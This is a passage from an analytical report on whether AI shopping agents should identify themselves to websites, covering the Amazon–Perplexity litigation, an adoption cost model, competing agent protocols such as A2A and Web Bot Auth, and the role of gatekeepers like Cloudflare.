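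The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect. Chesney, who considered the question close, allowed seven days for an appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17.

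On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

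The judges then asked who "accesses" Amazon. The statute applies to "whoever" does so, and they read that word to mean a person and held that the Assistant is a tool. They reasoned that sending instructions to a browser was not by itself entering Amazon's servers, so the user had entered them. The court did not choose between the parties' comparisons. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, and Amazon had replied that Perplexity's own marketing likened it to an efficient human shopper.

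The court also considered that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an agent. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon had argued the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, and that the court took this to show a worse shopping experience rather than lost goodwill. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

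The holding is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant under other laws and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. An agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers, rather than through the user's device, might also be treated differently.

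Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10, leaving in place an opinion that said an injunction would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. The new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a good deal because much of the ruling rests on what those servers did and did not do.

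### What the ruling does to the choice

Under the March injunction, a developer had a legal reason to identify its agent and accept a refusal, because carrying on unrecognised after Amazon had said no looked like hacking. In the model, M is the legal penalty a developer avoids by identifying its agent. If M was 2.5, identifying would have been the better choice even with D at 7 and no website checking. The August ruling removes most of that penalty for agents that work through the user's own device, and with M back at zero, no amount of checking makes identifying the better choice.

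The ruling did nothing to reduce D. It stopped Amazon from using the hacking laws against Comet on these facts, but it did not require Amazon to serve agents that identify themselves. A retailer can still block a labeled agent at once, whereas an unlabeled one may get in, and its developer now faces little risk under the CFAA. The ruling has probably made identification less attractive than it was in March for shopping agents at retailers that don't want them.

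Ropes & Gray advises developers that products are less likely to raise problems under the CFAA if the user's device contacts the website. These requests come from the user's own browser and internet connection, so they are hard to distinguish from the user's clicks. Requests from a developer's servers are usually easier to recognise, and their legal protection is less certain. If developers follow this advice, more agents will be hard for websites to detect.

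Contract terms restore part of the penalty. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles won a CFAA ruling in 2022. The district court later found that it breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray. In the model, with D still at 7, a contract penalty of 1.5 would lower the threshold to 50%.

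But Amazon's contract is with its customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since they are now the ones accessing the site. The café owner could lose an Amazon account because of a label the developer chose to omit. That penalty would influence the developer only if enough users found out and stopped using the agent. Goldman also worries that websites will add more restrictions to their terms, so that people have to check whether they are allowed to visit each one. He also sees a case for respecting Amazon's wishes, because Amazon made them clear.

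Leaving a label off an agent may be legally different from helping its users hide. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case in which, as he understands the murky facts, a software company helped ticket brokers avoid blocks by sending their requests through many network addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman thinks the Perplexity opinion encourages courts to look closely at what a developer does for its users, and that the developer becomes responsible for the access past some undefined point. A developer that keeps changing its product to defeat a website's detection seems closer to that point than one that never adopted a label.

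Websites can also still block agents by technical means, and Meta's assistant Muse is an early test of this. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On September 20, Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching its Conditions of Use. Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It said Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

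Amazon recognised Muse without a label, at least well enough to interrupt its users. An agent that will be caught anyway has little to lose by identifying itself. In the model, if websites that check could catch and turn away most unlabelled agents, raising U from 0 to 6, the threshold would fall to 29% even with D at 7. Wilson Sonsini's account of how Comet got past Amazon's earlier efforts suggests that detection is not yet that dependable. Browser makers could improve it. Rijo mentions that Chrome has begun testing a cryptographic way to prove that a session belongs to a human, though this method would have difficulty with an agent working inside a person's own browser.

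Few of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed before the ruling identified themselves. Their figures can't show what effect the ruling had, and Muse is only one later product. Identification may already have been unattractive to developers, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that most developers hadn't added it yet because so few websites were checking.

### What an early adopter can gain

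Amazon's argument gives developers a reason to identify their agents. Its spokesperson said that applications which buy from other businesses should "operate openly", and compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. A travel agency that deals openly with an airline can negotiate for a data feed or someone to call when a booking goes wrong, which it couldn't get by pretending to be a passenger. Some retailers accept shopping agents, as Marketplace reported, but a developer cannot make a deal with them for an agent it won't identify. Perplexity has been in litigation since November 2025 and now faces an amended complaint.

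The comparison is weaker when the retailer doesn't want a deal. Amazon's spokesperson said applications should respect a business's decision whether to take part, and Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out entirely. Identifying Muse would have made that exclusion easier to enforce.

Early identification should therefore start with agents whose main counterparties welcome them. If D is 0, the threshold in the model drops to 25%. An agent that reorders flour from wholesalers might be in this position, because wholesalers want the order and have little advertising to protect. Its developer may also influence the standard, since the first websites to read identifiers will build their software around whatever the first agents send. The developer is then less likely to have to redo its work, which could offset some of the expected cost of adopting a draft, although a small developer has no guarantee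 that anyone will copy its choices.

### Reasons to remain anonymous

Some people hide an agent for reasons other than avoiding a bill or a block. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in the appeal. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) warned that liability of the kind Amazon sought would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed its own *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) jointly with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others. After the ruling, EFF wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who make tools for users, and that even developers who only help people reach websites in new ways ask its lawyers about the risk.

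These groups argued against hacking liability, and someone could agree with them and still want agents to carry labels. In some cases, it would help to make agents traceable without publicly naming their users. A person researching a medical condition might accept that a court could identify them, as long as the pharmacy's website could not.

A label that reveals only that a visitor is an agent can spoil a journalist's investigation into whether a shop charges some customers more than others. The shop can show the standard price to any visitor it recognizes as an agent, without knowing the journalist's name.

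## Competing protocols and the cost of choosing among them

A developer that decides to identify its agents must still choose a protocol, and the options are confusing. For example, three unrelated protocols share the abbreviation ACP: IBM's Agent Communication Protocol; the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors; and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe offer for shopping (Branscombe, 2026, *The protocol proliferation problem*). These do different jobs, so a developer could use all of them. Other protocols do the same job in incompatible ways, so a developer may choose one and find that most websites chose another.

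### Six jobs in one purchase

Suppose the pottery starts selling through its own agent, and the café owner's agent has to find that agent to place an order. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) breaks this task into looking up a name, locating an address, reading a description, verifying who is behind the agent and deciding whether it is authorised to act. Agent Community maintains AID, one of the competing schemes, but acknowledges that the field had not settled on a single protocol by April 2026.

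The pottery's website needs to know which service is sending it requests. A request signature can show this, and an IETF working group is writing Web Bot Auth, a standard for such signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also proves an agent's identity, according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, a comparison on poppy.md, a site devoted to a newer protocol.

The two agents then have to exchange messages. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched, the pottery's agent publishes an *agent card* that describes what it can do and how to reach it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai et al., 2026) compares A2A with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has no central directory, and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes messages through a central coordinator. A developer would normally need only one of the three for a given exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) complements them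 by connecting an agent to tools such as the café's stock spreadsheet.

The pottery may also want proof that the café owner allowed the order. When an agent uses its owner's login, the records make it look as if the owner did everything. According to *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, called in October 2025 for delegated authority to replace this kind of impersonation.

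Some protocols for delegated permission compete directly with each other. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found that two teams had independently written proposals named AAuth. Poppy and PACT, which both concern whether a customer has let an agent act on their account, launched on the same day. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) is developing another option. Its *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes signed credentials that state what an agent may do and that another organisation can verify without prior arrangement.

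For payment, the pottery needs a checkout that agents can use and evidence that the owner approved the purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol supplies the checkout. Solenya explains that the shop provides product data and answers requests to create, update and complete an order, then takes payment through its own processor. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both supply the evidence, so they overlap with each other more than with the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

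Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he counts both payment schemes as contributions to open standards. He says merchants still need a common way to verify an agent's authority, and users need a way to withdraw it.

Lastly, someone has to reconstruct what happened if the order goes wrong. The IETF has only begun to discuss audit trails for this purpose, in its November 2026 session on tracing delegated actions. The agenda barred presentations of proposed solutions and gave the longest slot to debating what a working group should cover.

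The table gives the main protocols' sponsors and status. It lists Cisco's AGNTCY project under finding agents, although the project covers several jobs. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over AGNTCY (Linux Foundation, 2025). Its Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts A2A (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The entries for Web Bot Auth and Verifiable Intent draw on Edwards's *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026) and hectormart's *The Protocol wars*.

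| Job | Protocol | Sponsor or home | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Agentic Resource Discovery | Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face | Launched in summer 2026 | Branscombe |
| | AGNTCY | Cisco, then the Linux Foundation | Open-source project, donated in July 2025 | Linux Foundation |
| | AID | Agent Community | One of several overlapping schemes | Agent Community |
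| Proving which service sent a request | Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare; IETF working group | Standard in preparation; most downloaded identity scheme | Edwards |
| Agent-to-agent messages | A2A | Google, then AAIF | Stable version since March 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| | ANP | Its own developers | White paper and working software | Liu and colleagues |
| | BCS | Ant Group | Open-source software | Liu and colleagues |
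| Delegated permission | OAuth token exchange | IETF | Standard since January 2020 | Darinor |
| | AAuth (Hardt) | OpenID Foundation | Proposal feeding into its work | Flanagan |
| | AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Its two authors | Proposed extension to OAuth | Flanagan |
| | AI Identity Management System | IETF working group | Draft | Flanagan |
| | KYA-OS | Vouched, then DIF | A task force is refining it and building prototypes | Decentralized Identity Foundation |
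| Payment | AP2 | Google | On the market | World Economic Forum |
| | Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Open source since March 2026 | hectormart |
| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Specified for purchases inside ChatGPT | Solenya |
| Audit trails | None chosen | IETF | Exploratory session in November 2026 | IETF |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers, has concentrated on coordination. In November 2025, it asked its members to review a charter for a Web and AI Interest Group (W3C, 2025). By March 2026 the group had a task list, and *Standards landscape and liaisons activities* (Gandon, 2026) added the tasks of identifying missing specifications and coordinating with the IETF, the Linux Foundation and others.

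### A land grab or a division of labour

Edwards calls the competition among protocols a "land grab". He compared the protocols by their GitHub stars, software downloads and programming activity as of 19 November 2026. He concludes that developers have largely converged on A2A for messages and MCP for tools, but that verifiable identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Web Bot Auth is the most downloaded identity scheme, but it shows only which agent is making a request, not whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised. Edwards also found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most widely used.

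In October, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compared the aims of groups at the two standards bodies and reported "less direct duplication than you might expect". One IETF group is developing a way for publishers to say whether AI companies may train on their pages, but it leaves authenticating crawlers to the Web Bot Auth group. The two groups could appear to be competing because both deal with AI crawlers.

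Comparing groups in this way will tend to find little overlap, because each working group's charter limits its scope and its members have good reason to avoid work already under way elsewhere. The standards engineer Mark Nottingham argues that internet standards work is often more collaborative than competitive. But companies can publish protocols without a charter, and individuals can submit drafts to the IETF. Flanagan's own December article describes rival proposals for delegated permission, the area Edwards finds least settled.

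Edwards's measures have the opposite weakness. Downloads show that developers are fetching software, but not whether two popular packages compete with or complement each other. He also has a stake in the identity market, since he is chief executive of Authrty and cheqd and belongs to DIF's agents working group. Still, the two accounts are compatible. The official groups have divided the work fairly well, messaging has a clear leader, and most of the rivalry is in finding agents, delegating permission and authorising payments.

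### The price of four incompatible schemes

In the adoption model, a deployer pays 2 to identify its agent and gains 5 if every website recognises it, so it comes out ahead only if more than 40% of sites check. If 60% of sites check and all of them use the same scheme, the deployer gains 3, for a net gain of 1.

Now suppose the same 60% of sites split evenly over four incompatible schemes. Each scheme reaches 15% of sites, well below the threshold.

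| What the deployer supports | Sites that recognise the agent | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scheme of four | 15% | 0.75 | 2 | −1.25 |
| Two schemes of four | 30% | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
| All four schemes | 60% | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| A common base | 60% | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Supporting more schemes increases the deployer's loss, because each one adds 0.75 in access and costs 2. So the deployer identifies its agent under none of them, even though more than enough websites are checking.

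Websites are in a similar position. If 60% of agents identify themselves but are split evenly among the same four schemes, a pottery gains 1.5 and pays 3 to read one scheme, or gains 6 and pays 12 to read all four.

An even split is the worst case. When 60% of sites check, one scheme can pass the 40% threshold if more than two-thirds of those sites use it. If every site checked, two equal schemes could survive with 50% each, but three could not. Adoption therefore doesn't require every site to choose the same scheme, but it can't support many schemes at once.

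The calculation also assumes that every scheme costs the same to support, which is probably too pessimistic because a developer that has built one signing system can reuse much of it. If the first scheme costs 2 points and each of the other three costs less than a third of a point, supporting all four becomes worthwhile.

Uncertainty about which scheme will win also raises the risk of doing the work twice. Suppose a deployer expects one of the four schemes to take over the whole 60% but has no idea which. If it chooses now, it pays 2 and has a three-in-four chance of paying 2 again, so its expected cost is 3.5, more than the 3 it would gain once the winner had taken over. If it waits, it pays only 2 and meanwhile gives up only the access that a scheme with 15% of sites could provide. But a scheme can win only if some deployers choose it before the outcome is clear.

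The standards process offers limited help in choosing among protocols. OAuth is the system that lets people connect an app to their calendar, for example, without giving it their password. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes meetings in autumn 2026 at which the IETF's OAuth group considered permission for agents. She warns that the proposals vary in maturity, and that discussion by the group does not make any of them a standard.

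### Why a sponsor might want incompatibility

Suppose scheme A has 45% of sites and scheme B has 15%. A deployer would get a net benefit of 0.25 from A and a net loss of 1.25 from B, so it chooses A. If the two schemes became compatible, either one would cover the combined 60% of sites and give the deployer a net benefit of 1. A's customers would gain 0.75, but they would no longer have a reason to prefer A. If A's sponsor earns money when people choose its scheme, it may resist compatibility even though its customers would benefit.

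Katz and Shapiro reached a more general version of this result in their 1985 paper on network effects. Firms with large networks or good reputations tended to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society overall, while firms with small networks tended to favour it.

A sponsor can also gain from controlling what its protocol does. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones are easy to find, or can be found at all. A search company could value that influence more than any fee for the protocol.

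hectormart argues that payment protocols amount to governance frameworks, because they define what counts as valid authorisation and who is liable when a purchase goes wrong. The article identifies six main contenders, which differ on who should control the standard. A card network might reasonably accept slower adoption in return for writing those rules itself.

A sponsor has less to protect in messaging. Google Cloud sells services for building and running A2A agents, and those agents are more useful if they can reach agents on Microsoft's or Amazon's systems. Google can therefore profit from A2A without owning it. This may partly explain why messaging converged before discovery and payment, although messaging protocols also had a head start over some of the newer schemes.

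### Translation and shared foundations

A *gateway* is software that sits between agents and the services they call, and it can spare a developer from supporting every scheme separately. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) reports that the open-source gateway agentgateway manages routing, policy and monitoring, and can exchange one access token (data that shows a service what its holder may do) for another if its operator configures it correctly. In the model, a gateway that cut the cost of each extra scheme to 0.25 would lower the total for four schemes to 2.75, leaving the deployer ahead by 0.25.

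But a gateway that solves the compatibility problem can also lose information needed for attribution. Trent asks whose token a service receives at the end of a chain of agents. If the gateway sends its own token, the pottery's records will point to the gateway, and anyone trying to find the café owner will need the gateway operator's logs.

Rival schemes can avoid some of this translation if they share a lower layer, and the OAuth token exchange standard is a plausible candidate. Darinor explains that a single token under this standard identifies both the person who delegated the task and the software acting for that person. The competing permission schemes could ask for consent in different ways and still issue tokens in this format, so the pottery would need only one program to read them. DIF's KYA-OS similarly works with existing types of identifier at the lowest of its three conformance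 levels.

In the model, this is the common base that restores the full 60% of sites. But two schemes could agree on who authorised an order and still describe a spending limit differently, so the pottery would need extra software to check whether an order for four hundred mugs exceeded it. Darinor also reports that most agent software does not use the standard, and that nobody yet enforces the chain of permission when agents pass a task along.

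### IBM's merger with A2A

IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 to connect agents on BeeAI, its open-source platform, and donated both to the Linux Foundation later that month. Google's A2A appeared in April with much the same purpose. By August the two teams had agreed to merge, as Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. Blair had led the IBM protocol, and Segal had co-led the initial development of A2A.

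In practice, IBM gave up its protocol. The team stopped active development, moved BeeAI to A2A, and published a migration guide and an adapter for making existing BeeAI agents work with A2A. In return, Blair took a seat on A2A's technical steering committee, with representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and four other companies.

After the merger removed one rival, A2A grew. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, and its supporters rose from more than 50 organisations in April 2025 to over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms all support it. These figures come from the foundation that hosts A2A, and an organisation can be listed as a supporter without using the protocol much, but A2A also leads in Edwards's usage data.

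The merger may not have caused that growth, since A2A already had Google behind it. The merger was also easy to agree on, because IBM's protocol was five months old, so few users had to move, and its small network gave IBM more to gain from compatibility than Google had. Two payment companies with millions of merchants each would find it much harder to agree.

In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which also hosts MCP. The foundation argues that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol. The donation reassures developers that Google cannot change A2A to suit its own products once others depend on it. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that AAIF had fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025. In October 2026, the foundation counted 305 (Agentic AI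 Foundation, 2026).

Google published A2A as a working protocol before it had everyone's consent, then handed it to a committee. This combines two ways of setting a standard that Farrell and Saloner compared in 1988. In their model, committees were slower than a market leader but more likely to reach agreement, and a mixture of the two did better than either.

Protocols hosted by the same foundation are not necessarily compatible. The Linux Foundation hosts both A2A and AGNTCY, which each offer ways for agents to find and message one another. AAIF's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that there was a big difference between having an open protocol and making it work with everything around it.

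### What three protocols record after an incident

Even if everyone adopted one messaging protocol, its records might not show who caused a harm. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with A2A, ANP and BCS. They built 975 pairs of simulated tasks, 325 for each protocol, in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in each pair had the same goal, tools and starting data, but all the agents behaved properly in one, while in the other a participant misused something it was normally allowed to publish or send. The team ran every pair with three language models, making 5,850 runs in total.

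For runs that ended in harm, a language model read two sets of evidence separately, under the same instructions, and attributed the harm to specific agents each time. One set contained only the protocol's own records. The other added links showing which agent was selected for a job, what it delivered, who relied on it and what changed as a result.

The score, F1, is 100% if the model names exactly the right agents, and lower if it misses a culprit or names an innocent agent. Naming the only culprit and one innocent agent would score 67%.

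| Protocol | Protocol's own records | With linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

BCS did best on its own records because its central coordinator logs who belongs to each session and where messages go. It still scored only 11.1% in cases that depended on whether the right participant had been chosen for a role. A2A's records showed what agents advertised and exchanged, but did not connect those events to the final harm. ANP's records helped with checking identities and diagnosing failed connections, but did not show which agent used a result.

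Most of the team list an affiliation with Ant Group, which makes BCS, so an independent test would be valuable. The tasks were also simulations, and a different ANP setup might keep different records. The gap between the scores for the two sets of evidence is more persuasive than the ranking, because both scores came from the same runs and the same reader.

The higher scores also depend on evidence that would be hard to collect outside a laboratory. The researchers could see what every agent did. After a real incident, several parties would each hold part of the evidence, as with the flood of page requests, and each might have reasons not to share it. Once investigators identified the responsible agent, they would still have to find its deployer.

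Poor records can weaken the incentive to check identifiers. In the model, checking is worth 10 to a website if every agent identifies itself. Suppose half of that value comes from being able to find the culprit after an incident, and that records make this possible only 20% of the time (using A2A's score as a rough success rate). The value of checking then falls to 6, and the share of agents that must identify themselves before checking is worthwhile rises from 30% to 50%.

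## How large web and payment companies drive adoption

Developers have to guess less about which protocols to support if a few companies choose for thousands of websites. A *gatekeeper* is an intermediary that can do this, such as a traffic-filtering company or a card network. Cloudflare, a gatekeeper, proposed Web Bot Auth, the standard for signing web requests, in May 2025. It was accepting the standard's signatures within two months, more than a year before an IETF working group adopted the draft.

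### How an agent signs a request

Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google describe each step in the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Suppose the café owner's shopping agent runs on its developer's servers. The developer first creates two matching keys. It keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone with the *public key* can check those signatures but can't produce new ones. The developer publishes the public key in a *key directory*, normally a file at a fixed location on a domain it controls.

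When the agent asks for the pottery's stock page, its software adds three header fields, which are lines of information that travel with a web request:

| Header field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature | The signature itself |
| Signature-Input | The parts of the request that the signature covers, the key that made it, and its creation and expiry times |
| Signature-Agent | The address where the public key can be found |

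The pottery's server reads the address, fetches the public key and tests the signature. It can save the key after the first request and skip the fetch on later ones. A *proxy*, a server that receives a website's traffic first and passes on what it accepts, can do this instead. Most deployments use a proxy, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), because it can reuse one fetched key for every site behind it.

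Anyone who gets hold of a signed request can send it again until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before.

The signature has to cover the domain the agent is contacting, but it can leave out the specific page and the contents of an order. A signature on the mug order could therefore show that the developer's service sent the pottery a request, but not that the request was for four hundred mugs. Meunier and Major let developers choose whether to cover the contents because most automated requests only fetch pages.

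If someone steals the private key, the developer's only remedy is to delete the matching public key from its directory, because the protocol has no way to tell websites that a key is no longer good (*revocation*). Each website keeps accepting the thief's signatures until its saved copy of the directory expires, which takes a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example.

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key from a particular directory, which in practice identifies the service that sent it. Meunier and Major state that it does not show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, and they leave identifying users and delegating permission outside the protocol. If the agent had signed its flood of page requests, the pottery would have known which shopping service to complain to, but it would still have needed that service's records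 to find the café owner.

### How a gatekeeper gets past the threshold

In the adoption model, a pottery that sets up its own checks has a cost of 3, and checking is worthwhile only once more than 30% of agents identify themselves. The cost is much lower for a pottery behind Cloudflare because the proxy runs the checks. If it falls to 0.3, the threshold drops to 3%. Websites behind the proxy have little reason to stop checking while they wait for agents to identify themselves, so the gatekeeper can keep y, the share of counterparties that check, high for as long as adoption takes.

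It can also raise y in one step, without each site having to decide separately. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Akamai, another large traffic-filtering company, also checks signatures for its customers and lets each decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the agents it verifies.

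A gatekeeper can also increase U, the penalty on unidentified agents, by slowing or refusing their requests. The table keeps D, the loss from being blocked or charged once recognised, at 7, and at that level no amount of checking made identification worthwhile without a penalty.

| U | What a deployer gains by identifying, at each site that checks | Share of sites that must check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200% |
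| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 33% |
| 8 | 9 | 22% |

If U is 5, the threshold falls to one third. If every website on Cloudflare checked and no others did, U would have to be almost 8. Counting websites is a crude measure, though, because a shopping agent may do most of its business with a few of them.

This pressure can cause adoption without making the adopters better off. If every site checks, with D at 7 and U at 5, a deployer that signs is 1 worse off than before anyone checked. It signs anyway because not signing would leave it 5 worse off. High adoption under a gatekeeper is therefore weak evidence that deployers like the system.

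Gatekeepers and websites, rather than the standard, penalise agents for not signing their requests. Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender, and that their document gives websites no grounds for treating it differently. Because a person's browser does not normally sign its requests either, a website has to suspect that a visitor is an agent before it can penalise it for not signing. The website can then refuse the request and ask for a signature, which an honest developer with a key could supply automatically.

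### Default settings can push either way

Many site owners keep the default settings, so a gatekeeper's choice of defaults matters a great deal. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into search, agent and training, and let customers set a rule for each. From 15 September its new defaults blocked agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements, according to an article by TinyFish, a web-agent company. The article includes an invented interviewee, but it cites Cloudflare's changelog for this point.

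When a site owner blocks a category of crawlers, the block can extend to companies the owner has never heard of. PPC Land, which covers online advertising, reports that Cloudflare can update a customer's robots.txt file as new crawlers enter a blocked category. An owner who wants an exception for one company may have to turn this feature off.

Blocking by category is easiest when an agent identifies itself, so these defaults could raise D more than U. If D rose from 7 to 12 while U stayed at 5, identifying would again be worth only 1 per site and the threshold would return to 200%. A gatekeeper encourages signing when it treats unsigned agents worse than signed ones, but it may discourage signing if it blocks all the agents it can recognise.

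In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six web agents to test sites with various defences. Only ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers, yet Cloudflare's Turnstile check stopped it. Two agents without signatures got past every defence in at least one configuration. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT Agent's headers prevented Turnstile from verifying it quickly. This looks more like a technical failure than a policy of punishing agents that sign, but a developer would lose access either way.

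### From proposal to working-group draft

Meunier (2025) announced the proposal and a live demonstration to the IETF's HTTP group on 15 May 2025. According to Rijo's history, Cloudflare began using the proposal less than seven weeks later, on 1 July, when it added signatures to its verified bots programme. It began its trial of charging crawlers the same day.

On 28 August Cloudflare added a category for *signed agents*. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that individual users now direct many bots, which makes it harder to tell harmless bots from malicious ones. In October Cloudflare and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, published a registry format to help websites find the keys of agents they had not encountered before.

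The IETF approved a charter for the working group on 23 October 2025, but the group did not adopt the protocol draft until 1 September 2026. By then, several large companies were using it.

| Company | Part in the system | How fully |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | ChatGPT Agent signs its outbound requests |
| Google | Signs | Experimental, and only for some requests |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Signs | Signs browser traffic with a key for the whole service; plans separate keys for customers |
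| Cloudflare | Checks | Validates across its network, once an operator has registered its key directory |
| Akamai | Checks | Validates at its proxy; each customer sets the response |

Rijo also lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that have released support for the protocol. Oddly, Amazon's cloud business signs requests for other companies' agents while its online store tries to keep some agents out.

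Websites cannot rely on signatures alone to exclude impostors while a company signs only some of its requests. In May 2026, Google published instructions for verifying its experimental signatures but said that it signed only a subset of requests. It advised websites to keep checking network addresses by default and treat signatures as a supplement. A site that rejected every unsigned request claiming to come from Google would turn away some genuine ones.

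The draft is not yet a finished standard, even though a working group has adopted it, and early users have already had to deal with a change. The Signature-Agent field once held plain text, but the current draft requires a more structured form. Meunier and Major let websites continue to accept the old form because some deployments still send it. This is a minor example of early users having to redo work, and an influential group of them reduced the amount.

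### How much agent traffic carries signatures

Most public evidence on signing comes from counts of products rather than requests. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests in both Staufer and colleagues' survey and Fayolle and colleagues' tests. These counts don't show what share of traffic is signed, because one popular agent could send more requests than all the others combined.

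The volume of automated traffic is no better a guide. Fortune (2026) reports that bots make up about 57% of web traffic by Cloudflare's count, but this includes search crawlers and other bots that are not AI agents. TinyFish repeats a claim from a personal blog that verified agents account for 84% of identified AI browser traffic. Even if this figure were right, it would leave out unidentified agents. "Verified" is also broader than "signed", since Cloudflare accepts other proofs of identity, such as a published list of network addresses.

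Cloudflare and Akamai are well placed to publish a better number, the share of requests from known agents that carry valid signatures, along with an estimate of how many agents their systems miss. Until they do, the share of agents that identify themselves (x in the adoption model) is unknown for the protocol with the strongest backing.

### Why card networks reuse the scheme

A shop may want to refuse most bots but still sell to an agent whose user has asked it to buy something. Signatures can solve part of this problem for card networks. According to *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate the agent. Cloudflare (2025) announced that American Express would also use it in its programme.

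This reuse is one of the clearer examples of rival schemes sharing a common base. The card networks do not each need a separate way to prove which agent sent a request. Each can add its own payment rules on top, while proxies check the same kind of signature for all of them.

PPC Land reported that Cloudflare also planned ready-made rules that would let shops admit agents that use Visa's or Mastercard's scheme. A shop could then turn away most other automated traffic without losing sales from these agents. In the model, such a shop has a low D because it wants recognised agents to buy, and a high U because it refuses the rest. With D at 3 and U at 5, a deployer needs only 20% of shops to check.

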